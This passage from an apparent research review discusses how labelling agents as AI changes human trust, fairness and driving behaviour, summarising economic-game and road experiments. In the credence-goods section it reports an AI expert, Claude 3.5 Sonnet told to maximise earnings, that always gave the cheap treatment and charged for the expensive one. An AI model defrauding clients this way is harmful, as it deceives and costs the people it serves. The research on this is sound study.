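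Selectors picked the best available option in 57% of rounds, down from 68% in groups with only human candidates. They could have found the more profitable candidate in 76% of rounds by choosing whoever wrote the longer reply. They still earned more than selectors in the all-human groups, because bots returned so much that even careless choices were often profitable. Missing labels therefore harmed selectors only by keeping them from earning even more.

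After the game, 83% of participants in the mixed groups thought that at least one player had been a bot, but so did 55% in the all-human groups. A general suspicion that bots are present doesn't help people much in choosing a candidate.

### What the labels changed

In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots. Half the groups also saw an icon that labeled each candidate as a human or a bot. The bots worked the same way in both conditions, so the comparison shows the effect of the label.

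At first the label put bots at a disadvantage. In the first two rounds, selectors who saw the icons chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53%. The same selectors expected more points from bots (13.7) than from humans (12.1), so low expectations can't explain the gap. This looks like the machine penalty in a setting where avoiding the machine also hurts the person who avoids it.

In the second half of the ten-round game, the preference reversed, and selectors chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. The shift is larger than it looks because some trios contained two human candidates, so even a selector who chose a bot whenever one was available would have done so in only about 78% of rounds.

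Selectors' predictions also improved. By the final round, selectors with labels expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. They still underestimated the bots by 1.8 points, and the labels had no clear effect on how much they overestimated humans. Over the whole game, they earned an average of 2.7 points less than the best possible, compared with 3.9 less without labels.

Each condition had only 15 groups, and neither the early preference for humans (p = 0.038) nor the later preference for bots (p = 0.045) is strong evidence alone. But a third experiment with 18 rounds found the same reversal.

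In the longer game, people also learned something without labels. In its second half, selectors in the unlabelled groups chose bots in 50% of rounds and humans in 41%. Selectors in both conditions came to choose humans less often, but with labels they chose bots instead, while without labels they tended to keep their points, though they still invested in about nine rounds out of ten. Selectors who made less accurate predictions were more likely to keep their points, which fits the idea that confusion about partners discourages trust in general. The labels raised earnings less than they had in the ten-round game, probably because the extra rounds helped everyone, so they seem mainly to have made learning faster.

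The human candidates mostly didn't respond to the competition by offering more. In the ten-round game with labels, they returned less in later rounds, which protected their earnings even though selectors chose them less often. Over 18 rounds, returning less no longer protected their earnings, which fell in the second half with or without labels.

### Two running estimates instead of one

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of labels with a standard model of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule. After each experience, a person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

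new estimate = old estimate + α × (actual return − old estimate)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The following example uses an invented α of 0.5, a starting estimate of 12 points, bots that always return 19 and humans that always return 11.

| Round | Chosen candidate returns | No labels: one estimate | Labels: estimate for bots | Labels: estimate for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
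| 1 | Bot, 19 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 12 |
| 2 | Human, 11 | 13.25 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | Bot, 19 | 16.1 | 17.25 | 11.5 |
| 4 | Human, 11 | 13.6 | 17.25 | 11.25 |

After four rounds, the selector without labels expects 13.6 points from any candidate, which is too high for a human and far too low for a bot, so the selector has no reason to prefer either. More rounds don't fix this, because the single estimate keeps moving between about 13.7 and 16.3. The selector with labels expects 17.25 points from bots and 11.25 from humans, and so chooses bots.

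Without the label, someone who noticed that long replies go with high returns could also keep two estimates, one for partners who write long replies and one for the rest. The label just makes the right way of sorting partners obvious from the start.

Real selectors fell between these extremes. Jiang and colleagues fitted a model in which a surprise from one kind of candidate can also change the estimate for the other kind. Without labels, selectors expected less from bots after disappointing experiences with humans, and more from humans after bots were generous. With labels, experiences with humans had almost no effect on expectations of bots, although in the ten-round game selectors still credited humans with some of the bots' generosity. Allowing separate estimates improved the model's predictions only in the labelled groups.

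The 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment found no such learning. One possible reason is that a selector who learns that bots are generous earns more by trusting them, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma who learns that a bot tends to cooperate may also see a chance to exploit it. Participants also played a single partner throughout, so they could not compare humans and bots directly.

### When clients can't judge what they need

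After each round of the partner game, everyone saw what both candidates would have returned. Clients of doctors, mechanics and financial advisers often get no such feedback, because even after paying they can't tell what they needed. Economists call such services credence goods. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested what happens when the expert is an AI.

Each client is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. Four experts post their prices, and the client either picks an expert or stays out of the market and earns 1.6 points. If the problem is solved, the client earns 10 points minus the price. The expert learns what the problem is and can use a treatment that costs 6 points and always works, or one that costs 2 and solves only small problems. In the basic version, an expert can use the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive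 one.

The AI expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximise its earnings, which went to a human participant. It always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. In one version, where the high price was 5 points, a client with a small problem gained 5 points and a client with a big problem lost 5. The average was zero, so clients were better off staying out. Human experts had the same incentive to cheat, but only about 30% of them intended to defraud at least one client.

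When clients knew that the experts were AIs, between 44% and 50% approached one, depending on what example data the AI had received, compared with 66% when the experts were human. Human and AI experts posted different prices, so the label alone doesn't explain the difference. Clients were right to be cautious about the AIs, and arguably should have been more cautious. Clients in the human market averaged about 1.9 points each. Those facing the AI with only instructions averaged 0.9, including those who stayed out, and those facing AIs with example data averaged slightly less than zero.

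A liability rule, which forced experts to solve the problem, removed the difference. About 78% of clients then approached an expert of either kind.

Erlei then let human experts decide whether to hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI. Clients always saw which experts had done this, so every AI was labelled. Only the information about its objective varied. In some markets, the AI's objective was always the expert's profit. In others, experts could choose among four objectives, including maximising the combined earnings of expert and client or making those earnings equal. The table shows results from the basic market without liability.

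| AI's objective | Clients approaching, objective hidden | Clients approaching, objective shown | Points per client, hidden | Points per client, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the expert's profit | 70% | 56% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Chosen by the expert | 66% | 80% | 1.7 | 2.9 |

In the top row, disclosure lowered trust and clients did better. The share of clients who chose experts who had kept the decisions for themselves rose from 20% to 53%. The market was no more efficient, but experts' average income fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points. In the bottom row, disclosure raised trust and clients also did better. The share who picked a profit-maximising AI fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked an AI that maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Market income was 74% of its potential, compared with 52% when the objectives were hidden.

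This is intent disclosure. Every condition included the label, so disclosing intent achieved more here than the label alone. But the experiment made intent disclosure unusually easy, because the stated objectives were true and the experts, who didn't know that clients might see them, had no reason to pick one just because it sounded kind. A real company could advertise one objective and give its AI another. With the liability rule in place, showing the objective made no significant difference to efficiency or incomes.

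### Where people start from

People have expectations of a labelled partner before they have any experience with it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer an AI to a human. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each setting on how capable people would think the AI was and how much the task called for personal treatment.

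People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task seemed impersonal. On average, they favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and humans by 0.50 standard deviations when either failed. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where they resist it.

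Results vary widely around these averages. For the settings that favour AI, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67 after removing outliers, so in some of them people will still slightly prefer a human. The newest articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022, when few people had used a modern chatbot. The preference for AI was also weaker in studies that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes, so what people say about an AI poorly predicts whether they will rely on it.

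*A race to belief* (2025) finds a similar divide. Participants choosing between AI and human informants quickly favoured the AI on factual matters and the human on social ones, but showed almost no bias before they began weighing the question. Another large meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), puts consumers' average resistance to AI at 0.21 standard deviations, but argues that this resistance is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

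These findings don't show whether people's preferences are correct. Someone may prefer an AI for factual questions because it is more accurate, or because they don't check its answers. *A race to belief* raises the possibility that people defer to AI on facts without enough scrutiny.

### When "AI" is too broad a category

The partner-selection results favor labels, but they come from bots that were generous, similar to one another and met repeatedly. If all the bots had been stingy, labels should still have helped people learn that, since a separate estimate for bots can fall as well as rise, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this. Such learning would also require clear feedback, which people can misread. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people judge AI by what humans find hard. When an AI fails at something easy for a human, they take it as strong evidence that the AI is bad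 in general, even though its strengths and weaknesses may follow a different pattern from a human's.

Variation among agents is a more serious problem. Suppose half the bots return 19 points and half return 3. The average bot then returns 11, the same as the average human in the example above. A selector who keeps separate estimates for "bot" and "human" ends up with the same number for both, so the label is useless. The selector needs to know which particular bot this is.

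The bots in the experiment all ran on the same model, and their returns varied much less than humans' returns. When Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to five other language models, four of them also returned more than humans did. But those models weren't told to make money for anyone. Erlei's AI was honest or dishonest depending on its stated objective, which people can't learn from the word "AI".

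People may also be too quick to treat AIs as alike. In an experiment with 684 people, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, described an assistant named Ezal, either an AI or a human, who deliberately installed malicious software at work to get an excuse for falling behind. The AI's act worsened participants' moral judgements of AIs in general, but the human's act didn't change their view of humans in general. The study measured attitudes towards a fictional case, so it doesn't show that anyone would stop relying on AI.

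In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found across 13 studies with 3,724 participants that people generalised more broadly from the failures of government algorithms than from those of human officials. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. Labelling an agent only as "AI" could therefore lead people to distrust a reliable agent because of a bad one, or to trust a bad agent because of the good reputation of others.

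People can make finer distinctions when they know what an agent is doing. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students decided task by task how much to trust a general-purpose AI agent. They trusted it least with an action that was irreversible and visible to other people.

When someone meets an AI only once, a label is of little help unless they have already dealt with similar AIs. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) found that people in one-shot games expected AI to be slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). Jiang and colleagues' selectors started out avoiding bots they should have chosen, and needed several rounds to change their minds. They didn't have to meet the same bot twice, though, because what they learned from one applied to the next. In the same way, a label can help a receptionist who gets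 a call from an unfamiliar AI, but only if earlier AI callers behaved similarly.

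## Fairness: what people offer a machine and accept from it

Someone who bargains with a machine decides how much to offer it and how low an offer to accept from it. An AI label could affect these choices differently. A person who thinks money is wasted on a machine may offer it very little, but may also accept its low offers, thinking that a refusal would punish nobody. The machine would then do badly when people make the offers and well when it makes them.

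### Low offers from a computer

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, found that responders in the ultimatum game accepted small shares more often when a computer had drawn the split at random than when another person had chosen it. A dollar is worth the same either way, so the people who refused it from a human were punishing someone for unfair treatment as well as objecting to having less.

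Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they accepted or rejected offers to split $10. Each participant first met ten people who would supposedly make the offers, then played ten rounds with them and ten with a computer. In fact the researchers had fixed every offer in advance, and the two sets were identical: five even splits, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. Any difference in responses therefore came from what participants believed about the partner.

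Participants refused the $1 and $2 offers significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from supposed humans also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region linked to anger and disgust, than the same offers from the computer. The study was tiny, with four very low offers per participant from each kind of partner, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

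A computer doesn't intend to insult anyone, and it has no use for the $8 it would keep. Blount's random draw removed the intention but still divided the money between two people, so intention seems to matter by itself. Sanfey and colleagues' computer removed both the intention and the human recipient, so their results can't separate the two effects. In *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity*, responders rejected a share of less desirable coins more often when a human proposed it, but some also rejected it from a computer, so some people apparently dislike an unequal deal even when nobody is to blame for it.

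### Who gets the machine's money

Von Schenk and colleagues' experiment on machine payoffs bears on the other half of the explanation. The table shows how often participants chose the more generous of two splits, depending on who collected the partner's share.

| Partner, and who collects its money | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| Human, who keeps it | 30% |
| Machine, for an uninvolved participant | 24% |
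| Machine, for its programmer | 24% |
| Machine, no information given | 14% |
| Machine, which keeps it | 13% |
| Machine, for nobody | 9% |

Some of the drop remains even when a human collects the machine's money. People shared a little less in the second and third rows than in the first, although another person loses the same amount from a selfish choice in all three. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that putting a machine between two people makes the recipient seem more distant.

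They also estimated that a participant who was ahead of a human partner would give up about 53 pence to raise that partner's payoff by £1. The figure was about 31 pence when the partner was a machine earning money for a human, and roughly zero when no human received the machine's earnings. Participants who were behind put almost no weight on the partner's earnings in any version.

Participants who were not told where the machine's money went seem to have assumed something that excused their selfishness. When asked afterwards, 42% said that nobody got it. Only 18% said so among 150 people who read the same instructions but did not play, and so had no selfishness to excuse. Of the 160 earlier studies the researchers reviewed, 132 also left participants free to believe that nobody got the money.

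In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) studied both making and accepting offers in the same game. In their laboratory in Osaka, 78 people bargained over 100 points with another participant or with GPT-5.4, a recent language model. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, they make a counteroffer, and if the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final offer. Each new stage cuts the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

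Two purely selfish players would settle at once, with 16 points for the second. At the last stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36 to them. To prevent this, the second player would have to offer 60 points at the middle stage (60 × 0.6 = 36), keeping 40 points, worth 16 to the second player. The first player can therefore offer 16 at the start and expect the second to accept. Real people made far more generous opening offers, averaging 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI.

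In a third condition, a participant's pay could depend on what an AI had earned against somebody else. Participants had to infer from the instructions that the AI's points in their own game could go to another person. Average offers to the AI stayed at 38.3, but people accepted 98% of the AI's offers below 50 points, compared with 86% when its points went to nobody and 85% when a human made the offer. They seem to have been unwilling to reject an offer that another person might gain from, but also unwilling to give that person more.

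This evidence is thin. Each condition had only 26 people, and the test of acceptance rates treated their repeated decisions as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The AI also opened with an offer of 40 points nearly every time, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have responded to an offer of 10.

People don't always give a worse deal to an opponent they know is a machine. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents, but gave up more money when a human received the algorithm's earnings.

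### ChatGPT deciding for someone who gets paid

If people treat a machine less fairly only because they don't care what it earns, they should treat an AI that decides on a person's behalf almost as well as they treat the person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,552 people recruited online, of whom 2,905 played the games and 647 tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's.

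The players went through five games, and in each one ChatGPT supported one of the players. Depending on the group, ChatGPT made that player's decision either at random half the time or only when the player chose to delegate. In the transparent groups, the other player made two choices, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did. The researchers paid both people according to one randomly selected game, so the person ChatGPT played for always had money at stake. The table gives the average choices, with random takeover and delegation combined.

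| Choice | When the person decides | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: offer out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trust game: trusts the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: returns after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picks the most popular option | 69% | 60% |

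In the coordination game, both players name one of five planets and earn more if they match. People became less predictable when they had to match ChatGPT, which suggests some were trying to guess what a machine would pick.

Every row shows a change that tends to lose somebody money. Ultimatum offers fell by about 6%. The lowest acceptable offer rose by only 0.05 out of 10, which is statistically detectable (p = 0.027) but too small to matter much in practice. The rise still runs against the 2003 finding, because people were, if anything, slightly less willing to accept a low offer from ChatGPT than from a person.

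Expectations could explain some of these changes. Players had reason to offer ChatGPT less, because it accepted lower offers than people did, and to trust it less, because it often trusted others but gave little back. But expectations can't explain why players returned less after being trusted. The partner's move was given in the question, and it was the same whether a person or ChatGPT had made it. Players kept more when ChatGPT had made it, at the expense of the real person it was deciding for. They also rated themselves as less concerned about equality when AI made the other person's decision (2.99 against 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 4).

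The design may exaggerate the difference, since asking someone to choose once for a human and once for an AI encourages them to treat the two differently. Players also got no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn how ChatGPT behaved. The study used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, though nearly half the players had already used ChatGPT, and their reaction to it was not detectably weaker than that of the other players. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* is an earlier version of the same study, so its low ratings of AI's trustworthiness are not separate evidence.

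In the opaque groups, players knew that the partner might have delegated to ChatGPT but not whether this had happened. They expected plenty of delegation but still behaved as they did towards humans, so suspecting an AI had no measurable effect here. Only certainty changed how people played. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the choices into an index of how far they supported good payoffs. In the groups where players could see whether the partner had delegated, the index was 0.71 for human decisions and 0.63 for ChatGPT's. Partners in the opaque groups delegated 41% of the time, so players who averaged their behaviour accordingly would have scored about 0.68, but they scored 0.71.

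People may have sensed this. They delegated slightly fewer of their decisions when the other side would know (38%) than when it would not (41%), and they judged open delegation slightly less appropriate than hidden delegation. Hidden delegation was also fairly hard to detect. From the decisions alone, the 647 raters could identify ChatGPT better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. Raters spotted it more easily when they could also read its reasons, which tended to be technical and to mention expected payoffs often.

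Dvorak and colleagues also tried personalising ChatGPT. Some players answered seven questions beforehand, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT played as someone with those preferences. The other side knew this and treated it no better. Players thought the personalised version matched the player it stood in for more closely, but still not well.

Despite all this, average earnings often rose when ChatGPT was involved. It cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, and it made higher offers in the ultimatum game than people did. But much of the benefit from its cooperation went to the other player. In those games, ChatGPT was generous with the money of the person it represented, and the other player was less generous in return.

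### Do people judge machines by different rules?

One possible reason people treat an AI delegate worse is that they think different rules apply to it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various decisions were. Participants earned a bonus for giving the answer most others gave, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

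The British participants rated how appropriate it was to split £10 in each of 11 ways with someone who had no say. They rated an even split the most appropriate, whether a person chose it or left the choice to a language model. But they rated eight of the 11 splits lower when a model chose them, and the drop for the even split (about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1) was among the largest. The participants didn't explain their answers, but the ratings fit a simple objection to handing the decision over at all. If people had only wanted a model to be more generous than a person, they should have rated its even split no lower than a person's, or at least rated its most generous splits higher.

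The American participants judged refusals in the ultimatum game. They found refusing a low offer from a model no more acceptable than refusing one from a human, so the norm doesn't support the old idea that people should be more patient, or less, with a machine's low offers. Oddly, they found it more acceptable to refuse a *generous* offer from a model than from a human. They had no clear objection to a model refusing offers on a person's behalf. That could be useful, because in the mathematical model in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026), AI that refuses unfair splits spreads fairness more effectively than AI that offers generous ones.

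These norms concern how an AI should treat people. They don't show that people think it's acceptable to offer an AI less, so they can explain only part of the treatment that Dvorak and colleagues recorded.

### Three players and twelve points

People in a two-player game must deal with whoever they are given, but adding a third player lets them leave someone out. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points over ten rounds. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI". All 2,234 participants were actually human, and they didn't know their own labels, so a player labelled "AI" had no reason to bargain differently except in response to how the others behaved.

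Players propose a split by moving to a cell on a grid. If at least two players stay on the same cell for ten seconds, the deal is final. A player who hasn't joined gets nothing, even if the split sets points aside for them. Each point is worth 25.5 pence at the start and steadily loses value, reaching zero after two minutes.

Suppose Ann and Ben are labelled "Human" and Cal is labelled "AI". Ann proposes 6 points for herself, 4 for Ben and 2 for Cal, which is close to the average opening proposal from players in her position. Ben joins her after 14 seconds. If neither switches, the deal closes at 24 seconds, when a fifth of the time has gone and a point is worth 20.4 pence. Cal can take the 2 points, stay out, or try to win Ben over by proposing 6 points each and none for Ann. If Ben switches at 20 seconds, that deal closes at 30 seconds, when a point is worth 19.1 pence.

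| What happens | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal stays out | £1.22 | £0.82 | £0 |
| Cal joins Ann's deal | £1.22 | £0.82 | £0.41 |
| Ben switches to Cal's deal | £0 | £1.15 | £1.15 |

Cal has as much bargaining power as anyone else, and Ben would earn more by switching. But Cal has only a few seconds to act, and 41 pence is better than nothing, so a low opening offer can stand even though the rules don't favour Ann.

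In the real groups, players labelled "Human" who faced one opponent with each label initially offered 3.33 points to the "Human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players labelled "AI" made similar offers, as expected, since they didn't know they had that label. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled "Human".

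About 71% of the supposed AIs' shortfall in earnings came from worse terms, and about 29% came from being left out of deals. Supposed humans were in the final deal in 88.2% of rounds and earned 99.6 pence on average when they were. Supposed AIs were in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds and earned 87.3 pence on average when they were. Multiplying the gap in inclusion (4.7 percentage points) by the average earnings of those included gives 4.4 pence, and multiplying the gap in earnings (12.3 pence) by the average inclusion rate gives 10.6 pence. The split is only descriptive, because the players who get into a deal may be the ones who accept bad terms.

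The gap also appeared when all three players agreed, and it was nearly 12 pence. Whoever joined last usually got least, but players labelled "AI" were not noticeably more likely to join last. Players labelled "AI" also received about half a point less than other players who joined at the same point.

Players in the mixed groups averaged roughly 80 pence each, about the same as players in groups where everyone was labelled "Human". Players in groups where everyone was labelled "AI" averaged 77 pence, a difference that could be due to chance. Here the label mostly shifted money from one player to another, whereas a refused offer in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing.

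The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. In Jiang and colleagues' study, selectors learned to prefer labelled bots, but those bots were better partners than the humans. Here, players labelled "AI" were as good as everyone else, and proposers whose low offers are accepted learn only to keep making them.

About 9% of players said afterwards that they had doubted the AIs were real, which would probably make the measured gap too small. Dropout could also have distorted the result, because almost a third of those who joined a group left or failed a check. But the final sample contained 1,116 people labelled "Human" and 1,118 labelled "AI", so there is little sign that one label drove more people away.

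### The cost to the person represented

Godazgar and colleagues described the AIs to half of the groups as autonomous agents, and told the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0 pence a round with the autonomous agents and 14.8 pence with the delegates. Calling the AI a person's delegate did not clearly narrow the gap, although the data don't rule out a modest reduction. The team had set about 7 pence as the smallest difference that would matter, and the 90% confidence interval extended 0.1 pence beyond that.

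Different instructions may explain why this seems to contradict von Schenk and colleagues' results. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants directly who would be paid. Godazgar and colleagues, by their own description, mentioned that someone might have delegated, and players had to work out who would get the money while racing the clock. In the earlier experiment, people who had a reason to be selfish readily assumed that nobody was losing out. If this explanation is right, saying "I'm an AI calling for a customer" may do little for the customer, while "the customer pays whatever we agree" might do more. Nobody has yet compared such sentences in this game.

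There are other explanations, and more than one may be true. Proposers may expect an AI to accept less. That fits the lower ultimatum offers to ChatGPT, but not the smaller sums that players returned to it after it had trusted them. People may also care less about someone they can reach only through a machine, which fits both those smaller returns and the gap between 30% and 24% in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment. Or they may resent the delegation, and Niszczota and Antoniou's ratings offer some support for this. Resentment should be stronger when a partner chose to delegate than when ChatGPT took over at random, yet Dvorak and colleagues found no significant difference in prosocial behaviour between the two cases. I therefore put more weight on distance from the other person than on resentment.

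Whatever the cause, the loss falls on the person the agent represents, who may not be present. In the delegate groups, supposed AIs earned 73.0 pence a round and supposed humans 87.8. Under those conditions, a person who sends a labelled AI to bargain would need it to get results about 20% better than their own to break even. That gives people a reason to hide that their delegate is an AI. Whether the law should exempt AI delegates from identifying themselves depends partly on how large this loss is outside the laboratory.

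The disadvantage of openly using an AI delegate may shrink as delegates become common. A supposed AI fell behind a supposed human by 22 pence in groups with two "Humans" and by 12 pence in groups with two "AIs". If everyone used a delegate, nobody would be at a disadvantage, so the first people to use one openly would lose the most.

But the games differ from most real bargaining in ways that probably enlarge the label's effect. The 12 points were a windfall, and neither side had costs to cover or prices to compare. Players could communicate only by moving around a grid, and the largest possible bonus was £3.06. Companies already use AI to negotiate, as Walmart does with its suppliers, and those negotiations start from contracts and market prices. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with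 language models playing suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between humans. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the gains.

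## Aggression, rudeness and dishonesty towards known machines

In the bargaining experiments, the worst people could do to a supposed AI was leave it with nothing. Outside the laboratory, they can also block a machine's way, swear at it or lie to it. Aggression means behaviour meant to harm or obstruct, rudeness means insulting or contemptuous language, and dishonesty means giving false information for gain. Someone may do one of these without being inclined to the others, so each needs its own evidence. Much of that evidence comes from watching people with obvious machines, so it can't isolate the effect of telling people that an agent is an AI.

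### Why a cautious machine invites pushing

Karpus and colleagues illustrate the temptation with a traffic example. A broken-down truck narrows a road, and two cars approach from opposite directions. They can pass safely if both slow down. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push through and force the other to brake. If both push through, both have to stop and lose more time than if both had slowed down.

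Karpus and colleagues treat this as a prisoner's dilemma. But if a standoff is worse than giving way, for example because the cars might collide, the game becomes Chicken. The best move then depends on what the other car will probably do. The table uses invented numbers to show how many seconds a driver loses in each case.

| | Other car slows | Other car pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows | 5 | 10 |
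| Driver pushes | 0 | 30 |

Suppose human drivers slow down 60% of the time. A driver who pushes ahead then loses 12 seconds on average, and one who slows down loses 7, so a sensible driver slows down. If a driverless car slows down 99% of the time, a driver who meets it loses an average of 0.3 seconds by pushing ahead and about 5 by slowing down. With these numbers, pushing ahead becomes the better choice once the other car slows down more than 80% of the time.

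A driver can reach this conclusion without disliking machines. The label matters because it tells the driver what to expect before the car has done anything. It may also make the driver feel less guilty about pushing ahead. But a driver who thinks the software sometimes fails to notice other cars should wait, so the same label could have opposite effects on different drivers.

### The same car, marked and unmarked

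Wang and colleagues say a common real-world example of the machine penalty is drivers refusing to give way to autonomous vehicles at junctions. Experiments that change only a car's markings have less clear results.

TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) tested 60 British drivers in a simulator. They first read a sheet about how self-driving cars behave and how to recognise them by their roof sensor. In one task they had to cross a stream of 20 cars, with gaps growing from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. The self-driving and ordinary cars drove identically. Drivers who pulled out in front of a self-driving car didn't accept significantly smaller gaps than those who pulled out in front of an ordinary one, and a more conspicuous sensor made no significant difference.

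In another task, participants had to overtake a slow vehicle while a car approached in the overtaking lane. They pulled out in front of the approaching car in 9 of 120 drives when it was human-driven, 15 of 120 when it was self-driving with an inconspicuous sensor, and 21 of 120 when it was self-driving with an easily visible sensor. This pattern is consistent with people pushing in more when they can tell that a car is self-driving, but TRL judged the numbers too small to test, and four drivers accounted for 19 of the 45 cases. One of them pulled out in front of the self-driving car every time and never in front of the human-driven one. He said that the self-driving cars dropped back to let him in, although the simulator made every car do that.

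*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) did find that drivers indicated they would pull out into significantly smaller gaps when the approaching car looked automated. Eighteen men sat in their own cars beside a quiet Dutch road while a Toyota approached at 40 km/h. Each man lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have been willing to pull out. The same professional driver always drove the Toyota, but on some runs it carried a fake sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and he kept his hands low on the wheel.

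Before the last three runs with the "self-driving" car, half the men read that it drove very safely and predicted other road users accurately. Their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, a reduction of about 14 metres at that speed. The others read that it couldn't always detect its surroundings, and their gap barely changed (6.7 to 6.5 seconds). This comparison is weak evidence because the groups had only eight or nine men each and their average gaps already differed widely. The men also gave hand signals instead of actually pulling out, so a misjudgement put no one in danger.

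Earlier studies reviewed by Soni and colleagues also suggest that people's beliefs about automated cars affect how they behave around them. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers, those who believed in automated cars followed them more closely than they followed human-driven ones, while sceptics stayed further back. In another study, cyclists gave way to an automated car more often after reading negative information about it.

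*In the driver's mind* (2024) suggests that drivers accept smaller gaps around automated cars when researchers tell them how those cars behave, and otherwise treat the cars like any other. Its participants, who received no such information, overtook in the same way whether the oncoming car was automated or not. Two of the results above don't fit this explanation. TRL's drivers read about the cars' behaviour and still didn't leave clearly smaller gaps in front of them, while Soni and colleagues' drivers accepted smaller gaps even before they read anything about how the car drove.

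The most realistic test took place on public highways in Maryland in 2019, although the US road-safety agency published it only this year. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, made 48 trips in the same Cadillac. The car looked ordinary on some trips and on others had a roof pod, large "self-driving" signs and an illuminated panel reading "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". The researchers varied the driving style separately, with the driver controlling the car by hand on half the trips and a driver-assistance system keeping it in its lane and at the speed limit on the other half.

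| What other drivers did | No signs | "Self-driving" signs |
|---|---|---|
| Tailgated for at least 20 seconds | 11.1% (75 of 675) | 12.2% (177 of 1,448) |
| Cut in very close, among cars entering the lane ahead | 11.8% (51 of 431) | 13.5% (117 of 869) |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 2.5% (31 of 1,231) | 4.8% (128 of 2,686) |
| Stared for more than two seconds while passing | 2.9% (35 of 1,200) | 29.6% (758 of 2,558) |

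The differences in tailgating and cutting in were not statistically significant. If each car counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2 percentage points less tailgating with the signs to 4 points more, and from 2 points fewer cut-ins to 5 more. A large rise in aggressive driving is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

People mostly stared. Passing drivers also took longer to get by, and people in 28 cars took photographs. Earlier research has linked glances of more than two seconds away from the road to crashes. Some people probably stared because the car looked odd rather than because it was automated. The car looked equally odd whichever message its illuminated panel showed, so comparing the messages helps separate the two explanations. About 10% of following drivers tailgated when the panel indicated that automation was on, compared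 with 14% when it indicated that automation was off. Drivers were therefore less aggressive when told that the car was automated, though this is one significant result among many comparisons.

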